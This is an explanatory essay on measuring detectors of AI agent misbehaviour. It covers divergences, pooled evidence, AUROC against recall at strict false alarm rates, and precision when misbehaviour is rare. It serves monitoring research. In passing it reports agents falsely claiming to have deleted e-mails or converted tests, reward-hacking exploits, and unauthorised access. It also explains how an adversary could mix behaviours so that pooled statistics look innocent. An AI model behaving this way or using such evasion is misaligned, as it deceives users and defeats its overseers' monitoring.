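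The two measures fail differently because they give weight to different prevalences. Reid and Williamson use the result that total variation, KL and Jensen–Shannon are each a weighted average, over all prevalences, of how much the data can reduce the error rate in guessing whether a case is misbehaving. Total variation puts all its weight on a prevalence of 50%, where guessing without data would be wrong half the time and the detector with 80% recall is wrong 10.5% of the time. At a prevalence of one in 10,000, never raising an alarm produces 100 errors a week, all of them misses, while the detector produces 10,019. Total variation counts both kinds of error equally, but an operator wouldn't, because a missed sabotage attempt is far worse than a wasted review.

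KL divergence puts most of its weight on the lowest prevalences. As a result, a mark that appears in 1% of misbehaving sessions and never in other sessions makes the whole measure infinite. KL divergence may therefore suit rare misbehaviour less well than its weighting might suggest.

### Evidence pooled over many sessions

KL is much more informative when an operator judges many sessions together. Suppose that all the sessions from one user account, or from one version of a model, are misbehaving or all are innocent. Stein's lemma, also called the Chernoff–Stein lemma, gives the best false alarm rate for a group of n independent sessions when the miss rate is fixed:

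false alarm rate ≈ exp(−n × KL(P‖Q))

The likelihood ratio for a group of n sessions is the product of the sessions' likelihood ratios. KL(P‖Q) is the average log ratio of a misbehaving session, so a misbehaving group's log ratio will be close to n × KL(P‖Q). A threshold slightly below that value will catch most misbehaving groups. Innocent groups rarely reach it, because their likelihood ratio averages at most 1, so no more than one innocent group in R can have a ratio of R or higher.

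For 20 sessions in the log-deletion example, the formula gives a false alarm rate of exp(−10.2), or 0.004%. This is only a rough guide, since an alarm at eight or more deletions would catch 87% of misbehaving groups but flag 0.04% of innocent ones, about ten times the estimate. *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing* (Lungu and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reports much larger gaps when the miss rate has to be very low. For 50 tosses of a coin that lands heads either 60% or 25% of the time, the formula gives an error rate of about one in a million. The lowest achievable rate was 0.1% when the allowed miss rate was 1.6%, and 9.8% when it was 0.006%.

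Pooling also explains the infinite KL of the rare mark. If an account misbehaves in every session and each session has a 1% chance of showing the mark, checking 299 sessions will catch the account 95% of the time with no false alarms.

Real accounts rarely misbehave in every session, and mixing in innocent sessions quickly weakens the evidence. If only one in ten of an account's sessions involves misbehaviour, 14% of its sessions will contain a deletion, compared with 10% for an innocent account. The KL divergence drops from 0.51 to 0.008, so the operator needs roughly 64 times as many sessions for the same false alarm rate.

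Dependence between sessions can be just as damaging, because the KL values of separate sessions add up only if the sessions are independent. Suppose an account runs the same task 20 times, and the task legitimately requires deleting a log. All 20 sessions will contain a deletion, and an operator who treated them as independent would be almost certain that the account was misbehaving. If all sessions in a group always match, 20 sessions contain no more information than one, and the false alarm rate stays at 10%. Lami (2025), in *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications*, proves a version of the lemma for correlated observations. It replaces the KL of a single observation with the KL between whole sequences, divided by their length. For sessions that always match, this value goes to zero as the sequence grows.

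An adversary could also adapt to what the operator has already seen. *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements* (Brandão, Harrow and colleagues, 2013) considers an adversary that chooses the distribution of each new observation after seeing all the earlier ones. If the adversary's options include every mixture of its behaviours, adapting doesn't help it in the long run. The false alarm rate still shrinks exponentially, at a speed set by the smallest KL divergence between an available misbehaving distribution and an innocent one.

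That smallest KL can be zero. Brandão and colleagues give the example of an adversary with two biased coins, one landing heads a third of the time and the other two-thirds. If the adversary picks a coin at random before each toss, the results have exactly the same distribution as a fair coin's, so no number of tosses can tell them apart. An agent that varied its misbehaviour similarly could produce pooled statistics that look like those of good behaviour, even if each kind of misbehaviour would be easy to detect on its own.

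### Why divergences are hard to estimate

The examples so far assume known probabilities. Hardly any two real transcripts are identical, so if researchers estimated probabilities by counting how often each transcript occurred, two samples of innocent sessions would appear not to overlap, with a total variation of 1 and an infinite KL divergence.

KL is especially hard to estimate because it depends on events that may be too rare to appear in the sample. If one innocent session in a million showed the mark from the earlier example, KL would fall from infinity to 0.08, but the detector's performance would hardly change.

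McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that more sophisticated methods can't fully solve this problem. Even if researchers know P perfectly and have a sample of N innocent sessions, one in every N innocent sessions might look exactly like misbehaviour. A sample of N would contain no such session at least a quarter of the time, so the researchers can't confidently rule this out. If it is true, no likelihood ratio can exceed N and KL can't exceed ln N. A method that guarantees a lower bound on KL for every possible distribution therefore can't reliably give a bound above ln N, which is 6.9 for a thousand sessions and 13.8 for a million. Methods without such a guarantee can give larger values, and McAllester and Stratos propose one that they consider useful in practice.

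Divergence is easier to estimate if researchers first reduce each transcript to a few features or a classifier's score. Processing data never increases the divergence, so the true divergence for the reduced data is a lower bound on that for the full transcripts. A low result may just mean the features were badly chosen, so it doesn't prove detection is impossible.

A high result can mislead too, because a divergence measures every difference between the two sets of sessions. Suppose the misbehaving sessions come from a sabotage benchmark and the innocent ones from ordinary customers. If every benchmark session opens with a template that never appears in customer sessions, total variation is 1 even if the agents behaved identically, and a detector could learn to recognise the template. Differences in topic or length can also raise the divergence. A simple check is to compare innocent benchmark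 sessions with innocent customer sessions, since any divergence between them has nothing to do with misbehaviour.

### Where divergences are useful

A divergence can help settle whether a detection problem is worth attempting. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* argued that detecting machine-written text gets harder as language models improve, because its estimates of the total variation between human and machine text were lower for more advanced models. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) responded that a detector can pool several samples from the same source. If the total variation for one sample is 0.1, the paper's bounds imply that 1,000 independent samples are enough to bring both error rates below 1%. The two results are compatible, since the first limits verdicts on single texts and the second concerns verdicts on sources. *Towards Possibilities &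 Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the debate, notes that versions of the pooling result also exist for dependent samples.

Divergences also suit drift alarms, which warn that a system's overall behaviour has changed. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in finance, tested one in a simulation with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. The drift alarm compared the observed mix of actions with the expected mix, while another detector counted only prohibited actions. Both gave false alarms in at most 5% of clean runs. The drift alarm gave a median warning of 65 steps before the violation, against 12 for the other detector. However, it warned earlier because the simulated agents always changed their mix of permitted actions before they increased the prohibited one. It would not have this advantage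 if an agent went straight to the prohibited action, and a harmless change in customers' requests could set it off.

*Hodoscope* (2026) uses differences between groups to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet. It summarises each action, places similar summaries close together on a map, and highlights regions where one model's actions are much more common than those of others. Many of these differences are legitimate choices of strategy, so people decide which ones are misbehaviour.

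Developers can also use divergences to choose which features a detector should read, but the choice depends on the measure. Log deletion occurs in 50% of misbehaving sessions and 10% of innocent ones, while a rarer act occurs in 10% and 0.01%. Log deletion has the higher total variation, 0.40 against 0.10. The rarer act has a slightly higher KL divergence, 0.60 against 0.51, and a far higher likelihood ratio, 1,000 against 5. In the million-session deployment, flagging log deletions would raise about 100,000 alarms a week, while flagging the rarer act would raise about 110, of which ten would be true.

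Ranking features by their largest likelihood ratio puts the better one first here. But a mark that appeared in one misbehaving session in a million and never in innocent work would rank even higher, though it would almost never catch anything. The developer still needs each feature's recall and false alarm rate to choose between them.

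## Why can a detector rank cases well and still miss most of them?

AUROC averages a detector's recall over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. The invented company can tolerate only about 0.1%, so nearly all of that average comes from thresholds it would never use. At a false alarm rate of 50% it would get about 500,000 false alarms a week, yet recall at that rate counts as much towards AUROC as recall at 0.1%.

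### What AUROC guarantees

Suppose a detector has recall R at a false alarm rate f. An ROC curve never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so to the left of f its height is at most R. The area above the curve is therefore at least f × (1 − R). That area equals 1 − AUROC, which gives

R ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC)/f

An AUROC of 0.95 guarantees at least 50% recall at a false alarm rate of 10%, but it guarantees no minimum recall at rates of 5% or below. To be sure of 50% recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the company would need an AUROC of 0.9995.

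Most detectors do better than this minimum, but two imaginary ones show how wide the range is. Detector A gives 90% of misbehaving cases a higher score than any innocent case and scores the other 10% no differently from innocent ones. Its ROC curve goes straight up the left edge of the plot to 90%, then follows a straight line to the top right corner. The area under the curve is 0.9 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95.

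Detector B scores one innocent case in 20 above every misbehaving case, and all other innocent cases below every misbehaving case. Its detection rate stays at zero until the false alarm rate reaches 5%, then jumps to 100%. The area under its curve is also 0.95.

At a false alarm rate below 1%, A has 90% recall and B has 0%. In the million-session deployment, A would find 90 of the 100 misbehaving sessions without a false alarm, while B would raise about 50,000 false alarms before its first true one. B is still better for some purposes, such as choosing which sessions a second, more accurate detector should check. If that detector could check 6% of all sessions, B would send it every misbehaving session, while A would miss almost a tenth of them.

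### Measures for strict thresholds

The simplest alternative to AUROC is recall at a fixed false alarm rate, such as 1%.

The convention of reporting recall at a low false alarm rate owes much to privacy research. A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini et al., 2022) argues that these attacks should be judged by their recall at very low false alarm rates. An attack that exposes a few people with near certainty is a serious breach of privacy even if it fails on everyone else, and an average measure such as AUROC hides this. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses about the rest. Its AUROC is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above chance. But at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, its recall is about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing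 would achieve.

*PSA*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites that paper and advocates the same practice for detectors of misaligned AI. It recommends reporting recall at false alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.1% to 1% as much space as 10% to 100%.

Some researchers who study detectors of machine-written text also follow the convention, because a false alarm can mean accusing a human writer of cheating. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, use recall at a 1% false alarm rate as their main measure and AUROC as a secondary one. On text that came straight from a language model, their two best detectors had recall of 91% and 94%, while two older classifiers were below 3%. A 1% false alarm rate is still far too high for the invented company.

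Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve between a false alarm rate of zero and some limit, such as 1%. Researchers often divide it by the limit, which gives the average recall over that range. On this scale, detector A scores 0.90 and detector B scores 0. Some software instead rescales partial AUROC so that random guessing scores 0.5, as in ordinary AUROC. Detector B then scores about 0.50 even though it catches nothing in that range, so readers should check which version a paper uses.

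*a generalization of roc auc for binary classifiers*, another forum post, describes a version that needs no cut-off. AUROC is the probability that a random misbehaving case scores higher than one random innocent case, and the post suggests replacing the one innocent case with N of them. With N = 100, a misbehaving case outscores all 100 innocent cases 90% of the time for detector A and 0.6% of the time for detector B.

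### Recall in recent tests

Gao tested how well AUROC predicts a probe's performance at a threshold fixed in advance. The study covers four settings, each with separate cases for training, setting the threshold and final testing. In each setting, Gao compared a detector that used only visible information, a probe that used the model's activations, and a joint detector that combined the two.

For each of two limits on the false alarm rate, 5% and 10%, Gao chose the lowest threshold that, with 95% confidence based on the calibration set, would keep the rate within the limit. (A later section explains how.) Gao then ran the test without adjusting the thresholds or anything else. Before looking at recall, Gao had decided that a useful detector should catch at least 80% of its targets at both limits. The table shows the joint detectors' results, with each threshold's actual false alarm rate in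 brackets.

| Setting | What the detector predicts | AUROC | Recall at the 5% limit | Recall at the 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% (0.7%) | 74% (2.3%) |
| LASR | Whether the model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% (2.4%) | 78% (9.1%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether a hijacking will succeed | 0.799 | 3% (0%) | 58% (20%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a web task will fail | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

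None of the detectors reached 80% at either limit. In the last setting, the calibration set was too small to support any threshold. Only AgentDojo involves something close to dangerous agent behaviour, so the other results mainly show how AUROC relates to recall.

The figures of 64% and 72% understate the detectors' performance, because the cautious thresholds produced far fewer false alarms than the limit allowed. If scores followed two bell curves of equal width, detectors with the same AUROCs would have caught only 48% and 57% at the false alarm rates Gao observed, so these detectors did better at strict thresholds than their AUROCs suggest. Some of the 969 requests in the refusal test also appeared in the training data, but recall at the 5% limit was still 71% on the 762 Gao classed as unseen.

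Detectors with similar AUROCs can also differ greatly in recall. On the high-stakes requests, the joint detector's AUROC was only 0.017 higher than the AUROC of the detector without activations, but at the 5% limit its recall was 64%, compared with 38% for the other detector. A developer who looked only at AUROC might have decided that the probe wasn't worth using.

The widest gap came from a probe in the AgentDojo setting that averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC was 0.92 for single attempts by the agent. But Gao applied alarms to cases, each made up of ten attempts at the same task, and at the 5% limit the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which a hijacking succeeded. This was partly because the calibration and test cases were mismatched, which a later section covers.

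Gao also found a case in which AUROC and recall moved in opposite directions. In the refusal setting, training to maximise partial AUROC up to a 10% false alarm rate lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit recall rose from 78% to 81% and the actual false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. An operator with that limit would have been wrong to choose the version with the higher AUROC. Gao had already seen the test results and calls the experiment exploratory. A similar attempt at the 5% limit cut recall from 72% to 57%, so this is not yet a dependable way to train detectors.

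Recall fell much more steeply when Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested deception probes in *AgentDecept*. Their agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated mail, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as a failing tool or an order from someone in authority. A language model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of its actions. In one run, an agent used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing and reported that it had deleted all the requested e-mails.

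The probe for explicit false claims had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini models:

| False alarm rate | Recall for explicit false claims | Recall for all three kinds of deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 18% |
| 2% | 57% | 36% |
| 5% | 100% | 74% |

The last column is for a detector that also looks for concealment and evasive wording. Its AUROC was 0.943.

The probe for false claims looks perfect at a 5% false alarm rate, but at 1% it misses four out of five deceptive runs. The false alarm rates in the table are per turn, while recall is per run. Since an average run has 16 turns, the share of honest runs with a false alarm could be higher than the rates in the table.

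An earlier study, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025), reported much better results, with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. Its probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies. But ordinary chat is an easy comparison because it differs from the deceptive replies in subject as well as honesty. An agent's honest report of a failed task may look much more like a deceptive reply than ordinary chat does.

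That doesn't fully explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues also set their thresholds on neutral turns. But their probes had a harder task because they read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed long transcripts written by other models, and so had no access to the internal state of the model that was deceiving the user. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of deception, so their results don't show whether probes have become better or worse.

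Some evaluations provide no curve. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for a yes-or-no verdict on 1,505 misbehaving answers and 1,505 innocent ones, so each model has only one miss rate and one false alarm rate. Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54), so some of the variation reflects how readily a model flags an answer rather than how well it recognises misbehaviour. Similarly, when asked to quote evidence, the models missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms.

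A miss rate can be misleading on its own. Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to detect sycophancy, which means bending an answer to suit the user, and tested it on code that exploited loopholes in a task instead of solving it. The model missed only 7% of these cases, but it also flagged 89% of the innocent ones. Training the same model on insecure code reduced its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to 0% and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%, but its miss rate on the loophole cases rose from 49% to 86%.

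### The dispute over precision–recall curves

A precision–recall curve plots a detector's precision against its recall at every threshold. The area under the curve, AUPRC, is the average of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each misbehaving case's score. A perfect detector has an AUPRC of 1, and random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the prevalence of misbehaviour.

AUPRC separates the two imaginary detectors, but the values depend on how common misbehaviour is:

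| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AUPRC if 50% of cases are misbehaving | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC if 1% are | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| AUPRC if 0.01% are | 0.90 | 0.001 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made the best-known argument for precision–recall curves in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot...*. When innocent cases far outnumber cases of misbehaviour, most alarms can be false even if the false alarm rate looks tiny on an ROC plot, and a precision–recall plot makes this visible. Many researchers have since treated the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) as the right measure whenever one class is rare.

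McDermott and colleagues (2024) disputed that rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. Their argument rests on writing the two areas in the same form. For a misbehaving case with score s, let FPR(s) be the share of innocent cases that score higher and A(s) the share of all cases that do. With prevalence π, and averaging over the misbehaving cases,

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(s)

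AUPRC = 1 − average of (1 − π) × FPR(s)/A(s)

The important difference is that AUPRC divides by A(s). If an innocent case outscores a misbehaving one, AUROC falls by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens. AUPRC falls 100 times as much when 0.1% of cases score higher than the pair as when 10% do. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two metrics should depend on which mistakes matter most, not only on how rare misbehaviour is.

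They also show that AUPRC can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are common. If an agent often cheats on coding tests but very rarely sabotages other work, a developer who selects detectors by AUPRC could choose one that is excellent at finding cheating but poor at finding sabotage, the more dangerous behaviour.

A medical competition shows how much AUPRC depends on the test set. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 teams' systems for spotting early cancer in images of the oesophagus. The highest AUPRC was 0.822 on the full test set, where about 12% of images showed disease. When the organisers resampled the images to give 100 healthy ones for each diseased one, the highest AUPRC was 0.532, from a different team. The team that led on the full set also had an AUROC of 0.920, but its system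 had to flag about 27% of the healthy images to find 90% of the diseased ones.

AUPRC's extra weight on high scores is an advantage for a misbehaviour detector, because reviewers with limited time will see only the highest-scoring cases. But AUPRC, like precision, holds only for the mix of cases in the test. Recall at a low false alarm rate is more useful, because an operator can use the two rates to calculate precision for any prevalence.

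### The case for keeping AUROC

Like recall and the false alarm rate, AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence. *ROC Curves and AUC*, a textbook chapter, describes this as both the strength and the weakness of ROC analysis. Researchers can compare results from test sets with different proportions of misbehaviour, provided the cases themselves are similar.

*CoT monitorability* (2026), a blog post about detectors that read a model's reasoning, favours the g-mean over the F1 score for the same reason. The F1 score combines precision and recall, so it can fall simply because a new version of the model misbehaves less often. The g-mean, √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate)), avoids this problem, but it barely changes when an already low false alarm rate falls further. With 80% recall, the g-mean is 0.890 at a false alarm rate of 1% and 0.894 at 0.01%. For the invented company, those rates mean 10,000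 and 100 false alarms a week.

AUROC can also be estimated more precisely than recall from a small sample. The 57% recall that Zhang and colleagues report is 21 of 37 runs, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 41% to 71%. The 19% is 7 of 37, with an interval of about 9% to 34%. AUROC compares each of the 37 runs with each of the 295 innocent ones, which makes 10,915 pairs, and its standard error here is about 0.02. That is still as large as the gap between 0.979 and a perfect score. In a test with fewer than 100 innocent cases, one false alarm puts the false-alarm rate above 1%, so "recall at 1%" means recall with no false alarms.

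Developers often need to compare detectors before anyone knows how many alarms the reviewers can handle. AUROC is a reasonable way to narrow down a model's 40 layers to the few that produce the best probes. But selecting by AUROC can wrongly eliminate a specialist detector, such as one that catches a single kind of sabotage almost every time and misses everything else. So it makes sense to check recall at a strict threshold before discarding any detector, and to base the final choice on recall at the false alarm rate the operator can accept.

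### Extending the curve beyond the data

Tests are often too small to measure recall at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Staley, Bhatt and Stastny (2026), in *Logit ROCs*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, propose a way to model the missing part of the curve. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. They report that ROC curves of detectors become straight lines when both axes use logits:

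logit(recall) = a + b × logit(false alarm rate)

Researchers could then estimate a and b at false alarm rates they can measure and extend the line to lower rates. The relationship is exact if the scores in each group follow a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails.

Different curves can fit the same measurements exactly but predict different recall at a lower false alarm rate. Suppose a detector has 85% recall at a false alarm rate of 10% and 60% at 1%. A straight line through both points on logit axes predicts 29% recall at 0.1%. If the scores of innocent and misbehaving cases instead follow two bell curves of unequal width, the same points predict 37%. The points are also consistent with 0.5% of innocent cases being hard negatives that outscore every misbehaving case, which would make recall at 0.1% zero.

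Unless it assumes a shape for the curve, the company knows only that its reviewers would find between 6 and 60 of the 100 misbehaving sessions each week. They can't find more than 60, because recall at 0.1% can't exceed recall at 1%. They can find about 6 by keeping the 1% threshold and checking a random tenth of the alarms.

Gao chose not to extrapolate, and set no threshold for a detector if the calibration data couldn't support one. That policy is safer for deciding whether to switch a detector on, but an extrapolated curve is more useful for deciding which detectors to test on more cases. Most of the extra cases can be innocent sessions, which are much easier to collect than real misbehaviour.

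## When misbehaviour is rare, how many alarms are true?

When misbehaviour is rare, usually very few alarms are true. In the million-session deployment, the detector with 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones a week, so its precision is only 0.8%. A reviewer would have to open about 126 flagged sessions to find one that contained misbehaviour. Precision is this low even though the detector is 80 times as likely to flag a misbehaving session as an innocent one, because there are 9,999 innocent sessions for every misbehaving one.

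### Bayes' rule

Let π be the prevalence, R the recall and F the false alarm rate. Out of N cases, πN are misbehaving, and the detector flags R × πN of them. The other (1 − π)N are innocent, and it flags F × (1 − π)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels N and leaves Bayes' rule:

Precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The rule is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of misbehaving cases for each innocent one. Dividing the true alarms by the false alarms gives

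odds after an alarm = π/(1 − π) × R/F

The first factor is the prior odds, meaning the odds of misbehaviour before anyone has looked at the case. The second is the likelihood ratio of an alarm. In the example, the odds after an alarm are 1/9,999 × 80, or about one true alarm for every 125 false ones.

Half the alarms are true when the likelihood ratio equals the number of innocent cases per misbehaving case, which is 9,999 here. With 80% recall, that requires a false alarm rate of 0.008%.

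The table shows the precision of four detectors, all with 80% recall:

| Prevalence | Likelihood ratio needed for even odds | Precision if F = 10% | If F = 1% | If F = 0.1% | If F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 47% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2% | 49 | 14% | 62% | 94% | 99% |
| 1% | 99 | 7% | 45% | 89% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.8% | 7% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7% | 44% |

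If misbehaviour becomes ten times rarer, the false alarm rate has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. Improving recall helps much less. At a prevalence of 0.01% and a false alarm rate of 1%, even a detector that caught every misbehaving session would have a precision of only about 1%.

The row that applies depends on the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding agent sessions and found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate could work well at that prevalence. Unauthorised access to real systems is far rarer. Anthropic's search found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, and a false alarm rate of one in a million would have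 produced about 480 false alarms alongside them. Both counts include only the cases that were found, and a later section covers how to measure prevalence.

### Recruits, spies and intruders

Psychological tests have the same problem when they screen for something rare. Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent Probability and the Efficiency of Psychometric Signs, Patterns, or Cutting Scores* (1955) discusses a questionnaire for army recruits that flagged 55% of the men who would adjust badly to military service and 19% of those who would adjust well. If 5% of recruits adjust badly, only 13% of the men it flags will adjust badly. Predicting that every recruit would adjust well would be right 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the questionnaire, although that comparison treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

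The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to security screening. It imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a lie detector test with an AUROC of 0.90:

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Other employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 5% |

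The stricter threshold makes a failed test ten times as informative, but eight of the ten spies pass. The Council concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. The test would be much more useful if investigators had already narrowed down the group. If half of the people tested were spies, 83% of those who failed at the first threshold would be spies.

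*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the argument to computer security. The example is a computer system that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. Prevalence is therefore one record in 50,000. A detector that flagged all 20 of those records, with a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, would also flag ten records unrelated to the intrusions, so its precision would be 67%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, its precision would be 0.2%.

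This example is somewhat less discouraging because each alarm concerns a single record, and an operator needs to catch only one of an intrusion's ten records to discover it. If the detector caught each record independently with a probability of 20%, it would still find 89% of intrusions, so the operator could choose a much stricter threshold. But records from one intrusion probably resemble each other, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the rest.

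### Detectors of hijacked agents

Few evaluations of AI detectors include this calculation. Abbasi and colleagues audited mixed test sets in which 16% to 86% of cases were attacks or anomalies. On those sets, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate would have a precision between 60% and 98%. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 14%.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors themselves, mainly on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic sessions in which agents handle e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. They set the threshold of each trained detector at the value that flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in its training data, and left it there. AlignmentCheck, which asks a language model to judge each action, used its own decision rule. The test set contained 831 attacked sessions and 825 innocent ones, from which they calculated what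 would happen if 2% of sessions were attacked:

| What the detector reads | AUROC | Recall | False alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features, such as session length | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 294 | 5% |
| General features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 203 | 8% |
| General features and the sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 58 | 24% |
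| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 15 | 100% |
| Actions (AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3) | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 233 | 7% |
| Actions (AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 324 | 5% |

The classifier that uses tool counts has a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but its precision is 0.076, so it raises 12.2 false alarms for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.4%. The invented company would get 77 true alarms a week and about 192,000 false ones.

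The sequence model's AUROC is only 0.057 higher, but its precision is three times as high. Part of the improvement in precision comes from a threshold that turned out stricter than intended. At that threshold, the model caught 68% of attacks in the test instead of the intended 80%, but it also flagged fewer benign sessions.

Much of the text classifier's apparently perfect performance came from the wording of the templates that generated the data, which a later section discusses. Even without that problem, zero false alarms in 825 innocent sessions would be weak evidence about a deployment of a million sessions a week. The 95% interval for the false alarm rate extends to about 0.4%. At that rate, the company would get about 4,000 false alarms a week, and only 2% of all alarms would be true.

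### Innocent work that looks suspicious

A detector's false alarm rate is an average over all kinds of innocent work. If h is the share of innocent cases that are hard negatives, then

F = (1 − h) × F(ordinary) + h × F(hard)

where F(ordinary) and F(hard) are the false alarm rates for the two groups. In Abbasi and colleagues' test, the classifier with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary innocent sessions and 39% of hard negatives. Hard negatives made up 27% of the innocent sessions but more than half of the false alarms.

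Changing the mix of innocent sessions has a large effect on precision, even when prevalence stays at 2%. The classifier's precision is 0.117 if every innocent session is ordinary, 0.076 with the mix in the test, and 0.039 if every innocent session is a hard negative. Going from all ordinary sessions to all hard negatives reduces precision as much as a fall in prevalence from 2% to about 0.6%.

A small share of hard negatives can cause most of the false alarms, even if the detector is accurate on other sessions. Suppose the invented company tests a detector only on ordinary sessions and measures 80% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate. It would expect about 1,000 false alarms a week. But if 1% of its innocent sessions are hard negatives, and the detector flags half of them, they will add about 5,000 false alarms to the 1,000 from other sessions. Precision will be 1.3% instead of the expected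 7.4%. Customers who use agents to test their own security, for example, could easily supply that many suspicious-looking sessions.

AlignmentCheck's results also depend heavily on which innocent sessions it is tested on. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it caught 87% of attacks on AgentDrift and 88% on AgentDojo, the set of recorded agent runs. But it flagged 31% of innocent sessions on AgentDrift and 3.8% on AgentDojo. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision would be 5% if the operator's traffic is closer to AgentDrift and 32% if it is closer to AgentDojo.

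Even with full information about a session, whether an alarm is true can depend on what the operator wants to detect. Abbasi and colleagues also had sessions in which an attacker planted instructions but failed to hijack the agent. The classifier flagged 22% of these sessions, which they scored separately. An operator looking for attempted attacks would count those alarms as true, while one looking only for compromised agents would count them as false.

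Reward hacking means raising a score without doing the task it is supposed to measure. For a reward hacking detector, the natural hard negative is an honest failure, because an agent that makes mistakes can also get a higher score than its work deserves. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) built a task to separate the two. An agent has to match orders to delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or by marking an order complete without matching it to a record. Kezendirane replayed each run to check for these actions and labelled it by what the agent did rather than what it intended.

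The main test used 60 runs by a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. The agent tried one of the two exploits in 14 runs, failed honestly in 35 and succeeded honestly in nine. Kezendirane excluded the other two runs, which contained only a different kind of exploit. The detectors also received a list of what each action had changed. One prompt named the two forbidden actions, and the other defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress.

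| Detector | Prompt | Exploit attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Any false progress | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Any false progress | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 |

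Changing the prompt made Llama either flag more of everything or miss most exploits. Gemini, a more capable model, caught up to nine of the 14 exploits and flagged only one honest failure. A simple program that looked for the two forbidden actions caught all 14 and flagged one honest failure. However, it had an unfair advantage because its rules closely matched the labels.

Llama also raised false alarms on honest successes. With the first prompt it flagged four of the nine, and in a larger study, with 162 failures and 113 successes, it flagged failures only modestly more often than successes. A test should therefore include plenty of ordinary work as well as hard negatives, because a weak detector may flag ordinary work almost as often.

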